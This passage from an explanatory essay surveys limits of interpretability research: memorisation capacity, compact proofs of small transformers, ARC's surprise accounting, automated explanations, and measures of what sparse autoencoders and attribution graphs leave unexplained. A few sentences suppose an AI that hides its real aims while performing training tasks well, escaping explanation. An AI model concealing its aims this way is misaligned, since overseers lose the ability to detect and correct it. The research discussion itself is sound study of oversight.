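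This estimate is rough because it extrapolates to a model 400 times larger than any tested on random text. Other experiments give lower figures. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites an earlier estimate of 2 bits per weight, based on invented facts. A test with random labels in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) gave 0.78. At those rates, the 8-billion-weight model could store 2 or 0.8 gigabytes.

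All these figures measure how much a network can memorise when there is nothing else to learn, and a model trained on real text may memorise less. One model with 8 billion weights was trained on about 7 terabytes of text, far more than it could store. When Morris and colleagues trained small models on web pages, the models memorised individual passages until they reached their capacity, then began to learn patterns that many passages share. With enough training text, the models were about as likely to complete a passage they had not seen as one they had.

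If a model did fill 3.6 gigabytes with arbitrary facts, no complete description of it could be much shorter, and Hendrycks and Hiscott would be right about the paragraph. But most stored facts don't need explaining, so an explanation of a language model could put its facts in a searchable list and explain only the procedures that look them up and combine them. Those procedures might be much shorter than the list, although nobody has measured them.

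Facts and procedures are hard to tell apart. Morris and colleagues give the example of a model that correctly answers "What is $2^{100}$?" The model may have memorised the answer or worked it out, and the output alone doesn't show which. Many of a model's rules of thumb probably lie somewhere on Vaintrob's range between memorising and generalising. In *On AI "Black Boxes"*, the policy writer Dean Ball argues that a model that gave every piece of information its own place would just mirror its training data, and that models are intelligent because they compress this information. He quotes Chris Olah's warning that most of a network's features may be so rare that researchers can never pick them out. An explanation may be able to leave out some facts without harm, but it could also leave out the procedure that someone most needed to know about.

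### Measuring an explanation by the length of a proof

Researchers have tried to measure how much work it takes to prove a guarantee about a network. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) trained 151 very small transformers, each with one attention head and no MLP, to read four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and return the largest. Their average accuracy was 99.92%.

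The networks' method is simple. The attention head gives each number about 3.4 times as much weight as the number one below it, then copies whatever it attends to. If the two largest numbers are 41 and 40, 41 gets about 77% of the attention they share and 40 gets 23%. Copying is unreliable for numbers below about 7, but this rarely matters because all four numbers are that small in only about 0.01% of cases.

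We can prove how accurate such a network is by running it on all 16.8 million possible inputs, which requires no understanding of how it works. Gross and colleagues used their explanation to write shorter proofs. One proof uses the fact that an attention head computes a weighted average. If the network is right on certain inputs with at most three different numbers, it must also be right on related inputs with four, so we only have to check the simpler ones. The shortest proofs simplify further by treating every number well below the largest as if it were the worst possible one. The table gives the averages over the 151 networks.

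| Proof | Operations needed | Accuracy it guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 141 trillion | 99.92% |
| Check inputs with at most three different numbers | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Also assume the worst about small numbers | 2 million | 70.2% |

Even a partial explanation made the proof about four million times shorter, while weakening the guarantee by less than five percentage points. Gross and colleagues also found that among proofs of the same length, the guarantee tended to be better when the network matched the simplified explanation more closely. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends using such proofs to test explanations that researchers have found in other ways, because explanations that are both accurate and simple produce better proofs.

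The shortest proofs lose accuracy because they use the worst case for each part separately. Suppose one component adds 5 points to the right answer when the last number is even and 1 when it is odd, and another does the reverse. Together they always add 6. A proof that saves time by checking them separately must count only 1 for each, so it can guarantee only 2. Gross and colleagues found ways to reduce such losses. Without one of them, the 70.2% in the table falls to 34.9%.

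They could not do the same for errors that had no pattern. In the calculation that decides where the head attends, one component was about 600 times stronger than the next, so their explanation kept only that one, which introduced a small error. But the calculation multiplies several matrices together, and when they simplified each matrix separately, they had to allow for the worst way the errors could combine. The resulting limit was so much larger than the real error that the proof guaranteed nothing useful. For example, if 100 components each have an error of 0.1 in a random direction, the errors mostly cancel and the total is typically about 1, but a proof that can't rule out that all the errors point the same way has to allow for a total of 10.

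Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short reason why such errors cancel. Their suspicion is a version of the hidden-structure argument, applied to a network small enough for a computer to check every input. A computer cannot run every possible input through a large language model, and short proofs would have to allow for errors from far more components.

### Counting surprise

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which supported this work, concluded that provable guarantees are unrealistic for large networks. ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting*, published in June 2024, proposes a weaker standard. Mathematicians can't prove that a tenth of the digits of π are zeros, but they expect it because nobody has found any pattern in the digits. ARC would allow the same kind of assumption in explanations of networks. For example, something in Olah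 and colleagues' vision network could in theory cancel the signal from an early curve detector to a later one. A proof would have to rule this out, but ARC's standard would allow the assumption that nothing cancels the signal until someone points out something that does.

ARC scores such an explanation in bits of surprise, and a lower score is better. An event with probability $p$ has $-\log_2 p$ bits of surprise, so a fair coin landing heads has 1 bit and ten heads in a row have 10. The score is the surprise that remains once we accept the explanation, plus the surprise of the explanation itself, meaning everything in it that just happened to work out.

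ARC's example is a circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates with eight inputs, which looks random but always outputs "true". With no explanation, each of the 256 inputs could have given either answer, so the surprise is 256 bits. An OR gate with random inputs outputs "true" three times in four, so noticing that the last gate is an OR reduces the remaining surprise to $256\log_2(4/3)$, or about 106 bits, and adds 1 bit to the explanation. Further patterns lead to the full explanation, which is that the bottom half of the circuit computes the opposite of the top half. One half therefore always outputs "true", which makes the last gate output "true" as well.

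| What we have noticed | Surprise of the explanation | Surprise left | Total in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 256 | 256 |
| The last gate is an OR | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 |
| The NOT gates in the two halves follow a pattern | 16 | 91.17 | 107.17 |
| The halves are exact opposites | 23 | 0 | 23 |

The third row shows a weakness of the method as a guide for researchers. Noticing the pattern of NOT gates barely improved the score, although little more was needed for the full explanation.

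Surprise accounting also gives a reasonable rule for memorised facts. If a network has memorised something and no explanation scores lower than a list of what it memorised, ARC accepts the list as the explanation.

By this standard, researchers can fully understand only tiny networks so far. ARC's *AlgZoo*, from January 2026, is a collection of networks that have 8 to 1,408 weights and do simple tasks, such as finding the position of the second-largest number in a list. ARC counts a network as fully understood when the explanation's total surprise is no more than the number of bits of selection that training used. For example, picking the best of 1,024 networks uses 10 bits. The table gives ARC's results for three of the networks.

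| Weights | Numbers in the list | Accuracy | ARC's understanding in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | Over 99.99% | Full, with about 40 bits of surprise |
| 32 | 3 | 98.5% | More or less full |
| 432 | 10 | 95.3% | Partial |

ARC's researchers worked out what five of the 432-weight network's 16 neurons do. Several of the five keep track of the largest number so far with one number left out. This is useful because leaving a number out changes the maximum only if that number was the largest, and the new maximum is then the second-largest. The researchers used this idea to build a network by hand that was right 99% of the time. But most of the other 11 neurons had dense connections, and the researchers could not match them to anything in their own design. They also could not estimate the original network's accuracy from their explanation as well as they could by running the network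 on random lists for the same computing time.

Nanda and colleagues explained a much larger network in 2023. Their explanation describes how the network gets its sums right, but ARC also wants an explanation to predict how often a network makes mistakes. A much less complete explanation could satisfy someone who only wants to know the method. Still, a model with 8 billion weights is more than 18 million times the size of the one ARC's researchers could not fully explain.

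ARC hopes to avoid this problem by having computers search for explanations, much as training searches for weights. In *Returning to ARC* (2026), ARC's executive director describes two bets behind the plan. One is that every surprising result of a computation has a good explanation, which he considers very likely because mathematicians and physicists have nearly always found one eventually. The other is that explaining what a network does is not much harder than training it. He puts the chance of that below 50%, and gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers unnecessary.

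*Obstacles in ARC's agenda* doubts that such a search would find what matters most for safety. An AI that hides its real aims may do its training tasks just as well as an honest one, so an explanation of why it does well need not mention those aims. The search would have to explain the hidden aims without wasting effort on every other detail that doesn't affect performance. An ARC researcher replied that the centre's answers had become much clearer by 2026, though not necessarily more comforting.

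### Who has to understand

ARC accepts that people may not be able to read the explanations it is looking for. It calls its approach ambitious and mechanistic, but perhaps not "interpretability". Whether such an explanation amounts to understanding depends on who needs to understand the system.

The philosopher Paul Humphreys calls a process "epistemically opaque" to a person who does not know everything about it that bears on whether to trust its result. It is essentially opaque if the person's nature makes it impossible for them ever to know all of this. Opacity is relative to a person and a time, so a network could be opaque to everyone today but not in 20 years, or opaque to each researcher on a team even though the team collectively knows everything relevant.

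Mathematicians faced this problem in 1976, when Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that neighbouring regions differ. They reduced the problem to nearly 2,000 arrangements of regions, which took far too many steps to check by hand, so they used a computer. Some mathematicians objected that nobody could survey the whole proof. In 2005 Georges Gonthier verified a later version with Coq, the proof-checking program that the Busy Beaver group also used. People can understand the strategy of the proof, and why Coq is reliable, without following every case. Gross and colleagues' proofs also combine a general argument that a person can read with a long calculation that a computer carries out.

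Large software systems also contain more than any one person knows. The Linux kernel has tens of millions of lines of code, and thousands of people have contributed to it. Someone who maintains the code for a network card knows that part well and relies on documented rules for how it interacts with the rest. Even seL4, which is thousands of times smaller than Linux, has a proof that few people would ever read in full. Engineers still say they understand these systems, because for almost any question they can find someone who knows the answer or can work it out.

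This is a better standard for neural networks than a single person's memory, and it allows an explanation to be longer than a paragraph. But programmers deliberately divide a kernel into parts and try to limit how each part can affect the others. Nobody did this for a trained transformer, in which every layer can read what all the earlier layers wrote to the residual stream. If a team divided a language model's components among a thousand people, each person might still need to know what all the others had found.

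### Explanations written by machines

Automated interpretability uses language models to examine parts of a network far faster than people can. In 2023, researchers at OpenAI had GPT-4 describe each of about 300,000 neurons in GPT-2. GPT-4 read passages that activated a neuron and wrote a short description, such as "words about time". A model then used the description to predict how active the neuron would be on other text, and the researchers compared these predictions with the real activations. Only about 1,000 descriptions predicted the activations well. Researchers have since used similar methods to label the features of sparse autoencoders.

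Good labels alone do not explain a network. Gao proposes a stricter test, in which researchers replace a model's activations with ones predicted from the descriptions and check whether the model still works. He wrote in 2025 that every existing technique scored exactly zero on the strictest measures his field could think of.

By 2026, AI agents could investigate a model's behaviour as well as label its parts. *Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) describes agents that look for unexpected behaviour in language models and explain it by editing the prompt to see what changes the answer. Other agents then predicted the results of these experiments, some using tools that read the model's activations and others using only the transcript. The tools made no difference to the accuracy of the predictions. Automation therefore already helps to explain behaviour through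 experiments on prompts, but this study gives no sign that it has made activations more informative. The transcripts may have contained most of what the agents needed, in which case the tools could still be useful for behaviour that leaves no trace in the text.

Barez and colleagues count automated interpretability and "introspective" interpretability, in which models interpret themselves, among the field's six main approaches. Both raise the problem of trusting an opaque system's explanations. Yogesh objects to systems that translate activations into sentences, because nobody can trace a given sentence back to the activations that led to it, and the system may describe thoughts that the model never had. A person who reads "the model is planning to check its answer" can't tell whether this describes the activations or is just something a language model is likely to write. Having a third model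 check the explanation doesn't remove the problem, especially if all three models learned from similar text and make similar mistakes.

Mathematicians avoid this problem when they use AI to write formal proofs. A much simpler program checks every step, so it doesn't matter how the AI found the proof or whether the AI is honest. Explanations of networks could be checked the same way if they came with proofs like those of Gross and colleagues. But the short proofs are still weak, even for a network that picks the largest of four numbers.

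People have to test an explanation in ordinary language by its predictions. They can ask what it implies about new inputs, run the model on them, and reject the explanation if its predictions are wrong. This catches many invented explanations, but it covers only the inputs that someone thought to try. *Returning to ARC* considers a case where AI systems have become much more capable than people and an AI assistant warns that another model is dangerous. If people can't check the assistant's reasoning, they may not be able to tell a real threat from a false alarm.

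## Does the unexplained remainder shrink?

Every explanation of a large language model so far leaves something out. If each new method left out less than the one before, researchers could expect to get close to a complete explanation eventually. To find out whether this is happening, they have to measure how much each method leaves out.

### Three ways to measure what is missing

The simplest measure compares activations. Let $x$ be a layer's activations at some token, $\hat{x}$ the explanation's version of them, and $\bar{x}$ their average over many tokens. The fraction of variance that the explanation leaves unexplained is

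$$\text{FVU} = \frac{\sum \lVert x-\hat{x}\rVert^2}{\sum \lVert x-\bar{x}\rVert^2}$$

where both sums run over the same tokens. A perfect reconstruction scores 0, and an explanation that always gives the average scores 1.

An explanation can score well on this measure without explaining the model's behaviour. Suppose a layer in a code-writing model has two neurons. One tracks the position in the line and has a variance of 99. The other is 1 inside a double-quoted string and −1 inside a single-quoted one, each half the time, so its variance is 1. An explanation that reproduces the first neuron exactly and replaces the second with its average, 0, accounts for 99% of the variance. But if later layers use only the second neuron to choose the closing quote, a model running on the explanation's activations would choose correctly only half the time.

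Researchers can catch this by putting the explanation's activations into the model, running the remaining layers, and measuring how much worse the predictions get. They often report the result as a percentage. If the model's normal loss is 2.0, deleting the layer's activations raises it to 8.0, and using the explanation's version gives 2.3, the explanation recovers 5.7 of the 6 points, or 95%. That percentage makes the explanation look better than it is. A rise in loss from 2.0 to 2.3 is equivalent to choosing among ten equally likely tokens instead of about seven. The last reductions in loss during training also take far more compute than the first.

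Even if the predictions stay just as good, the explanation may be wrong about what the parts do. Causal scrubbing, which researchers at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research introduced in 2022, tests this directly:

1. The researcher states which parts of the network matter for a behaviour and what information each one carries.
2. For each part that matters, she picks another input at random from those on which the part should carry the same information, and copies in the part's activation from that input.
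3. For every other part, she copies in the activation from any random input.
4. She repeats this for many inputs and compares the model's performance with its normal performance.

If the explanation is right, the swaps replace only information that the model was not using, so its performance should hardly change.

We can try this on the four-bit adder as it computes 11 + 6. According to the correct explanation, the wire from the twos column to the fours column carries a 1 when the numbers formed by the last two binary digits of each input add up to at least 4. They add up to 5 for 11 + 6 and to 4 for 7 + 13, so we can copy the wire's value from 7 + 13, and the answer is still 17. According to the wrong explanation, the wire carries a 1 whenever the first number has a 1 in its twos column. Both 11 and 2 do, so if this were right, we could copy the wire's value from 2 + 1. But that value is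 0, which changes the answer to 13.

A useless explanation can also pass the test. If every part depends on every detail of the input under the explanation, the only swap allowed is with the same input, which changes nothing. A good score therefore means little unless the explanation is also simple.

When Gao said in 2025 that every existing method scored zero on the strictest tests, he was referring to causal scrubbing and to replacing activations with ones predicted from written descriptions. Such tests show how far the field has to go, but not whether it is getting closer, because a poor method and a much better one both score zero. Researchers therefore use weaker tests, and Gao counts moving to stricter ones as progress. For example, when his team tested its circuits in weight-sparse models, it replaced everything outside them with average activations from all the training text, whereas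 earlier work had used averages from the task alone. He worries that researchers have little reason to adopt stricter tests, since a circuit that passes one looks no more impressive than an older circuit.

### What larger dictionaries leave behind

In 2024, Gao and other researchers at OpenAI trained a sparse autoencoder with 16 million features on GPT-4's activations. When they replaced the activations with the autoencoder's reconstructions, GPT-4 predicted text about as well as a model trained with a tenth of the computing power. The reconstruction error fell as the number of features grew, but the curve that best fit the results levelled off above zero. The researchers speculated that activations contain something, such as random noise, that a few features at a time can't capture.

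In *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) examined what autoencoders leave unexplained in three models with 2 to 9 billion weights. For each token, they subtracted the autoencoder's reconstruction from the model's activations, then looked for a fixed matrix that could predict this error from the activations.

Such a matrix might exist if, for example, a dictionary has features for "blue" and "square" but none for "red", which the network stores along a third direction. The error on anything red is then the activations' component along that direction, and a matrix that extracts this component predicts the error exactly. Predictable error can therefore be a sign that the dictionary has not yet learned some features.

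On average, about half of the error was predictable from the activations, although the share ranged from 15% to 72% between autoencoders. The size of the error was easier to predict than its direction, and the activations usually accounted for 70% to 95% of the variation in size. Larger autoencoders also mostly had large errors on the same tokens as smaller ones.

The unpredictable part of the error is harder to get rid of. In the middle layers, larger dictionaries reduced the predictable part but left the unpredictable part about the same size, as long as the number of active features stayed the same. A slower and better way of choosing the feature strengths cut the total error by 3% to 5% but hardly changed the unpredictable part. When Engels and colleagues trained a new autoencoder on each part, the one for the unpredictable part left more variance unexplained (59% versus 54%), and its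 features were harder to interpret. Putting the unpredictable part back into the model improved its predictions about as much as its size would suggest, so it doesn't seem to be random noise that the model ignores, although such noise would fit the other results.

These results give some reason to think that larger dictionaries alone will not eliminate the unexplained remainder. Outside the middle layers, the results are less clear because the unpredictable part of the error did shrink a little as dictionaries grew. Predicting the error also doesn't explain it, since the matrix gives the missing activations but not what they represent.

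### Following one answer through a model

A list of features does not explain how a model arrives at an answer. In *Circuit Tracing* (2025), Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic describe a method for tracing the model's steps. They trained a cross-layer transcoder, whose features read from the residual stream at one layer and help reproduce the MLP outputs at that layer and all later ones. Replacing the MLPs with these features gives a "replacement model".

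The largest replacement model for a small 18-layer transformer had 10 million features, and its most likely next token matched the original model's 50% of the time. The test was fairly hard because it used only tokens that the original predicted correctly but with less than 80% confidence. Errors build up as each layer works on the slightly wrong output of the layers before it.

To study a particular prompt, the researchers therefore correct the replacement model. At each layer and token, they add an "error node" that supplies the difference between the real MLP output and the features' approximation of it. They also reuse the original model's attention patterns, which determine how much each token draws on each earlier one. The corrected model then gives exactly the same output as the original. Error nodes have no inputs in the graph, so they affect the answer but their own values are unexplained.

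The resulting "attribution graph" connects the prompt's tokens, the active features, the error nodes and the output. If feature $s$ has strength $a_s$ and its connection to feature $t$ has weight $w_{s\to t}$, its contribution to $t$ is

$$A_{s\to t} = a_s\,w_{s\to t}$$

A feature's total input is the sum of the contributions from other features and from error nodes. If the only contributions are 3 from one feature and 1 from an error node, we can explain three quarters of the input.

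*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024. Given the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", the model continued with "Austin". This answer might have come from a memorised similar sentence, or from two steps, the first linking Dallas to Texas and the second linking Texas to its capital. The attribution graph contained both a two-step route and a shortcut. On the two-step route, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for capitals to make "Austin" more likely.

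The researchers then intervened in the original model. Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features but hardly affected the features for saying a capital, and the model named other state capitals. They also ran a similar prompt about Oakland to find features for California. When they replaced the Texas features in the Dallas prompt with these, the model answered "Sacramento". This is good evidence for the two-step route, because a memorised link from Dallas to Austin would not have produced the capital of California.

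In another case, the model had to follow the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" with one that rhymed. Features for "rabbit" were active before the second line began, and changing them changed how the line ended. The researchers found planned words like this in about half the poems they examined.

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Even for those prompts, they say, they found only a small fraction of the mechanisms involved. The estimate is their own rough judgement, but it is more informative than the published examples, which they chose because the method had worked.

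Some of the failures have a known cause. A model that reads "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" continues with "Sally". The graph traces this to the earlier "Sally", but not to the induction circuit that picked it out, because the method takes the attention patterns as given. In another test, the model refused a request, written in scrambled spelling, for malicious software. Almost every node on the scrambled words was an error node, so the researchers could not trace the refusal to its source.

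Ameisen and colleagues score graphs in two ways. The completeness score measures how much of the input to the most influential nodes does not come from error nodes. The replacement score is a stricter test, measuring how much of the influence on the answer can be traced back to the prompt. If a fifth of the input at every step came from error nodes, 64% of the influence would remain after tracing back two steps and 51% after three. One graph scored 0.80 for completeness and 0.61 for replacement.

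Full graphs can have millions of connections, so the researchers remove the less important nodes and count them as unexplained. The table gives the results for one prompt.

| Nodes kept | Completeness score |
|---|---|
| 236 | 0.87 |
| 137 | 0.83 |
| 55 | 0.70 |
| 27 | 0.58 |

Someone who wants a graph small enough to take in at a glance therefore has to accept a larger remainder.

Adding features to the transcoder improved the scores, with diminishing returns. Changing the design helped more. With the same number of features, the cross-layer transcoder got a replacement score of 0.61 on one prompt, while transcoders that worked on each layer separately got 0.37. But a lower reconstruction error did not make the mechanisms more faithful. When the researchers disturbed the corrected replacement model and the original in the same way, the effects were similar one layer later and increasingly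 different after that. Larger dictionaries did slightly worse on this test, even though they reduced the part of the remainder measured by reconstruction error.

Researchers from several organisations, including EleutherAI, Goodfire and Google DeepMind, have since worked with Anthropic to replicate and extend the method, according to Neuronpedia, a website that hosts interpretability tools.

### When other parts make up for a missing one

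Tests that remove a part of a network can also mislead because of self-repair, in which other parts compensate for the loss. Wang and colleagues found this in GPT-2 small, in the circuit that continues "Tom handed the keys to" with "Anna". When they removed the attention heads that copy Anna's name, other heads that had contributed little began to copy it, and the model still usually gave the right answer.

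Suppose head A adds 3 points to the score for "Anna", and head B adds 2 points only when A is missing.

| Heads removed | Points for "Anna" | Drop |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 0 |
| A | 2 | 1 |
| B | 3 | 0 |
| A and B | 0 | 3 |

If a researcher removes one head at a time, A seems to be worth one point and B nothing. The other two of the three points look like an unexplained remainder, although we know where they came from. She could instead hold B at its normal value while removing A, which would give A credit for all three points, but she would then be studying a state that the network never enters on its own.

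A network can compensate for a removed part even if no other part does the same job. Some heads lower the score of a word that earlier heads have already made likely. If researchers remove the earlier heads, the later ones lower the score less, so it falls by less than expected. Transformers also rescale their activations to a standard size before passing them to each component. For example, activations of (3, 4) have length 5, so rescaling them to length 1 gives (0.6, 0.8). Removing the 3 leaves (0, 4), which rescales to (0, 1). The second number grows from 0.8 to 1 even though no remaining component's output has changed.

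Removing parts in combination can expose self-repair, in which some parts compensate for the loss of others. But even 1,000 parts form 499,500 pairs, and the compensation may involve more than two parts. Because of self-repair, a part's importance depends on which other parts are working, so adding up the importance of each part does not give the share of the behaviour that researchers have explained.

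### The small part of the activity that the model can report

In July 2026, Anthropic published *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, which shows that an important part of a model's activity can have little variance. The title refers to a neuroscience theory that the brain has a small shared workspace, where information becomes available to many processes.

The researchers looked for directions in the activations that make a model more likely to say a particular word, either immediately or later in the text. They measured how a small change in the residual stream $h$ at layer $\ell$ and token $t$ affects the final layer at that token and later ones, $t'$, and averaged the result over 1,000 prompts:

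$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},\,t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,\,t}}\right], \qquad t' \ge t$$

The averaging removes effects specific to one prompt. Combining $J_\ell$ with the weights that turn the final layer into word scores gives one direction for each token in the vocabulary. The researchers define the "J-space" as everything that a few of these directions, usually no more than 25, can add up to.

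In the main model the researchers studied, Claude Sonnet 4.5, the J-space never accounted for more than 10% of the variance in a layer's activations, but it had a large effect on some kinds of answer. In one experiment, the model thought of an item in a category, such as a sport, and then named it. In another, it answered two-step questions like the one about Dallas. The researchers split the model's representation of the relevant concept into parts inside and outside the J-space, then swapped each part for the matching part of a different concept.

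| Task | Part swapped | Share of the concept's variance | Successful swaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naming an item | Inside the J-space | 6–7% | 59% |
| Naming an item | Outside | About 93% | 5% |
| Two-step questions | Inside the J-space | 10–15% | 61% |
| Two-step questions | Outside | 85–90% | 28% |

A swap succeeded in the naming task if it put the new item among the model's five most likely answers, and in the two-step task if it changed the top answer to match. When the researchers also held the J-space fixed in the two-step task, swaps outside it succeeded only 6% of the time. An explanation that left out the J-space could therefore account for about 90% of the variance and still miss most of what determines these answers, much like the explanation that left out the neuron for quotes.

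Activity outside the J-space matters too. After the researchers removed the strongest J-space directions at every token, the model could hardly answer two-step questions, but it still wrote fluently and did about as well as before on multiple-choice tests. In another experiment, they showed the model a passage in Spanish and replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the J-space. The model then named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez when asked for a famous author in the passage's language, but it still continued the passage in Spanish when asked to.

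Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary for general readers, concludes that most of what the model does, including using correct grammar and recalling simple facts, doesn't involve the J-space. Reading the J-space therefore shows researchers some of the model's reasoning but leaves most of its routine processing unexplained. We can't say what percentage of the computation this is, because share of variance doesn't measure share of computation. The method also finds only concepts that match a single token, and its results are mostly unreadable in the first third of the layers, so it may miss some of what the model can report.

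### What a levelling-off would prove

The results from these studies don't form a trend. OpenAI's researchers expressed the performance lost in GPT-4 as an equivalent amount of training computation, Engels and colleagues measured variance in other companies' models, and Anthropic's researchers scored graphs of their own models. None of them repeated an earlier team's test on the same model and text. To see whether the remainder is shrinking, researchers would have to keep a few models and tests fixed and apply each new method to them.

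People could explain more of a fixed model without catching up with the newest ones. In their survey, Barez and colleagues list incompleteness among the field's open problems. They also warn that the "interpretability gap", the difference between what models can do and what people understand about how they do it, may widen as models grow. Ameisen and colleagues' results are consistent with this. Their best transcoder for the 18-layer model had a reconstruction error of 11.5%, with 88 features active at a typical token. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, a more capable model, they used three times as many features in total, with 235 active at a typical token, but the error was 21.7%.

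Measurements are comparable within a single study when researchers apply one method to one model with larger and larger dictionaries. The error usually falls and then begins to level off, but it is hard to tell from the curve where it will end. The table compares two invented curves. In one, the error falls towards a floor of 10%, and in the other it falls by 30% with every tenfold increase in features.

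| Features | Error with a floor of 10% | Error with no floor |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 30% | 30% |
| 10,000 | 20% | 21% |
| 100,000 | 15% | 14.7% |
| 1 million | 12.5% | 10.3% |
| 10 million | 11.3% | 7.2% |
| 10 billion | 10.2% | 2.5% |

Someone who stopped at 100,000 features could not tell the curves apart, although one method would eventually explain nearly all the variance and the other would not.

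A real floor would be strong evidence that enlarging the same kind of dictionary is not enough. The rest might still be explainable, because the floor might come from the method's assumption that activations are sums of a few directions. Ameisen and colleagues, for example, gained more by changing the design of their transcoder than by enlarging it. Some of the remainder may also be noise or memorised detail that an explanation can leave out.

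Even an explanation with zero error could be incomplete. Ameisen and colleagues point out that a transcoder could reproduce every activation on its training text while computing something different from the model, and then make large errors on unfamiliar inputs.
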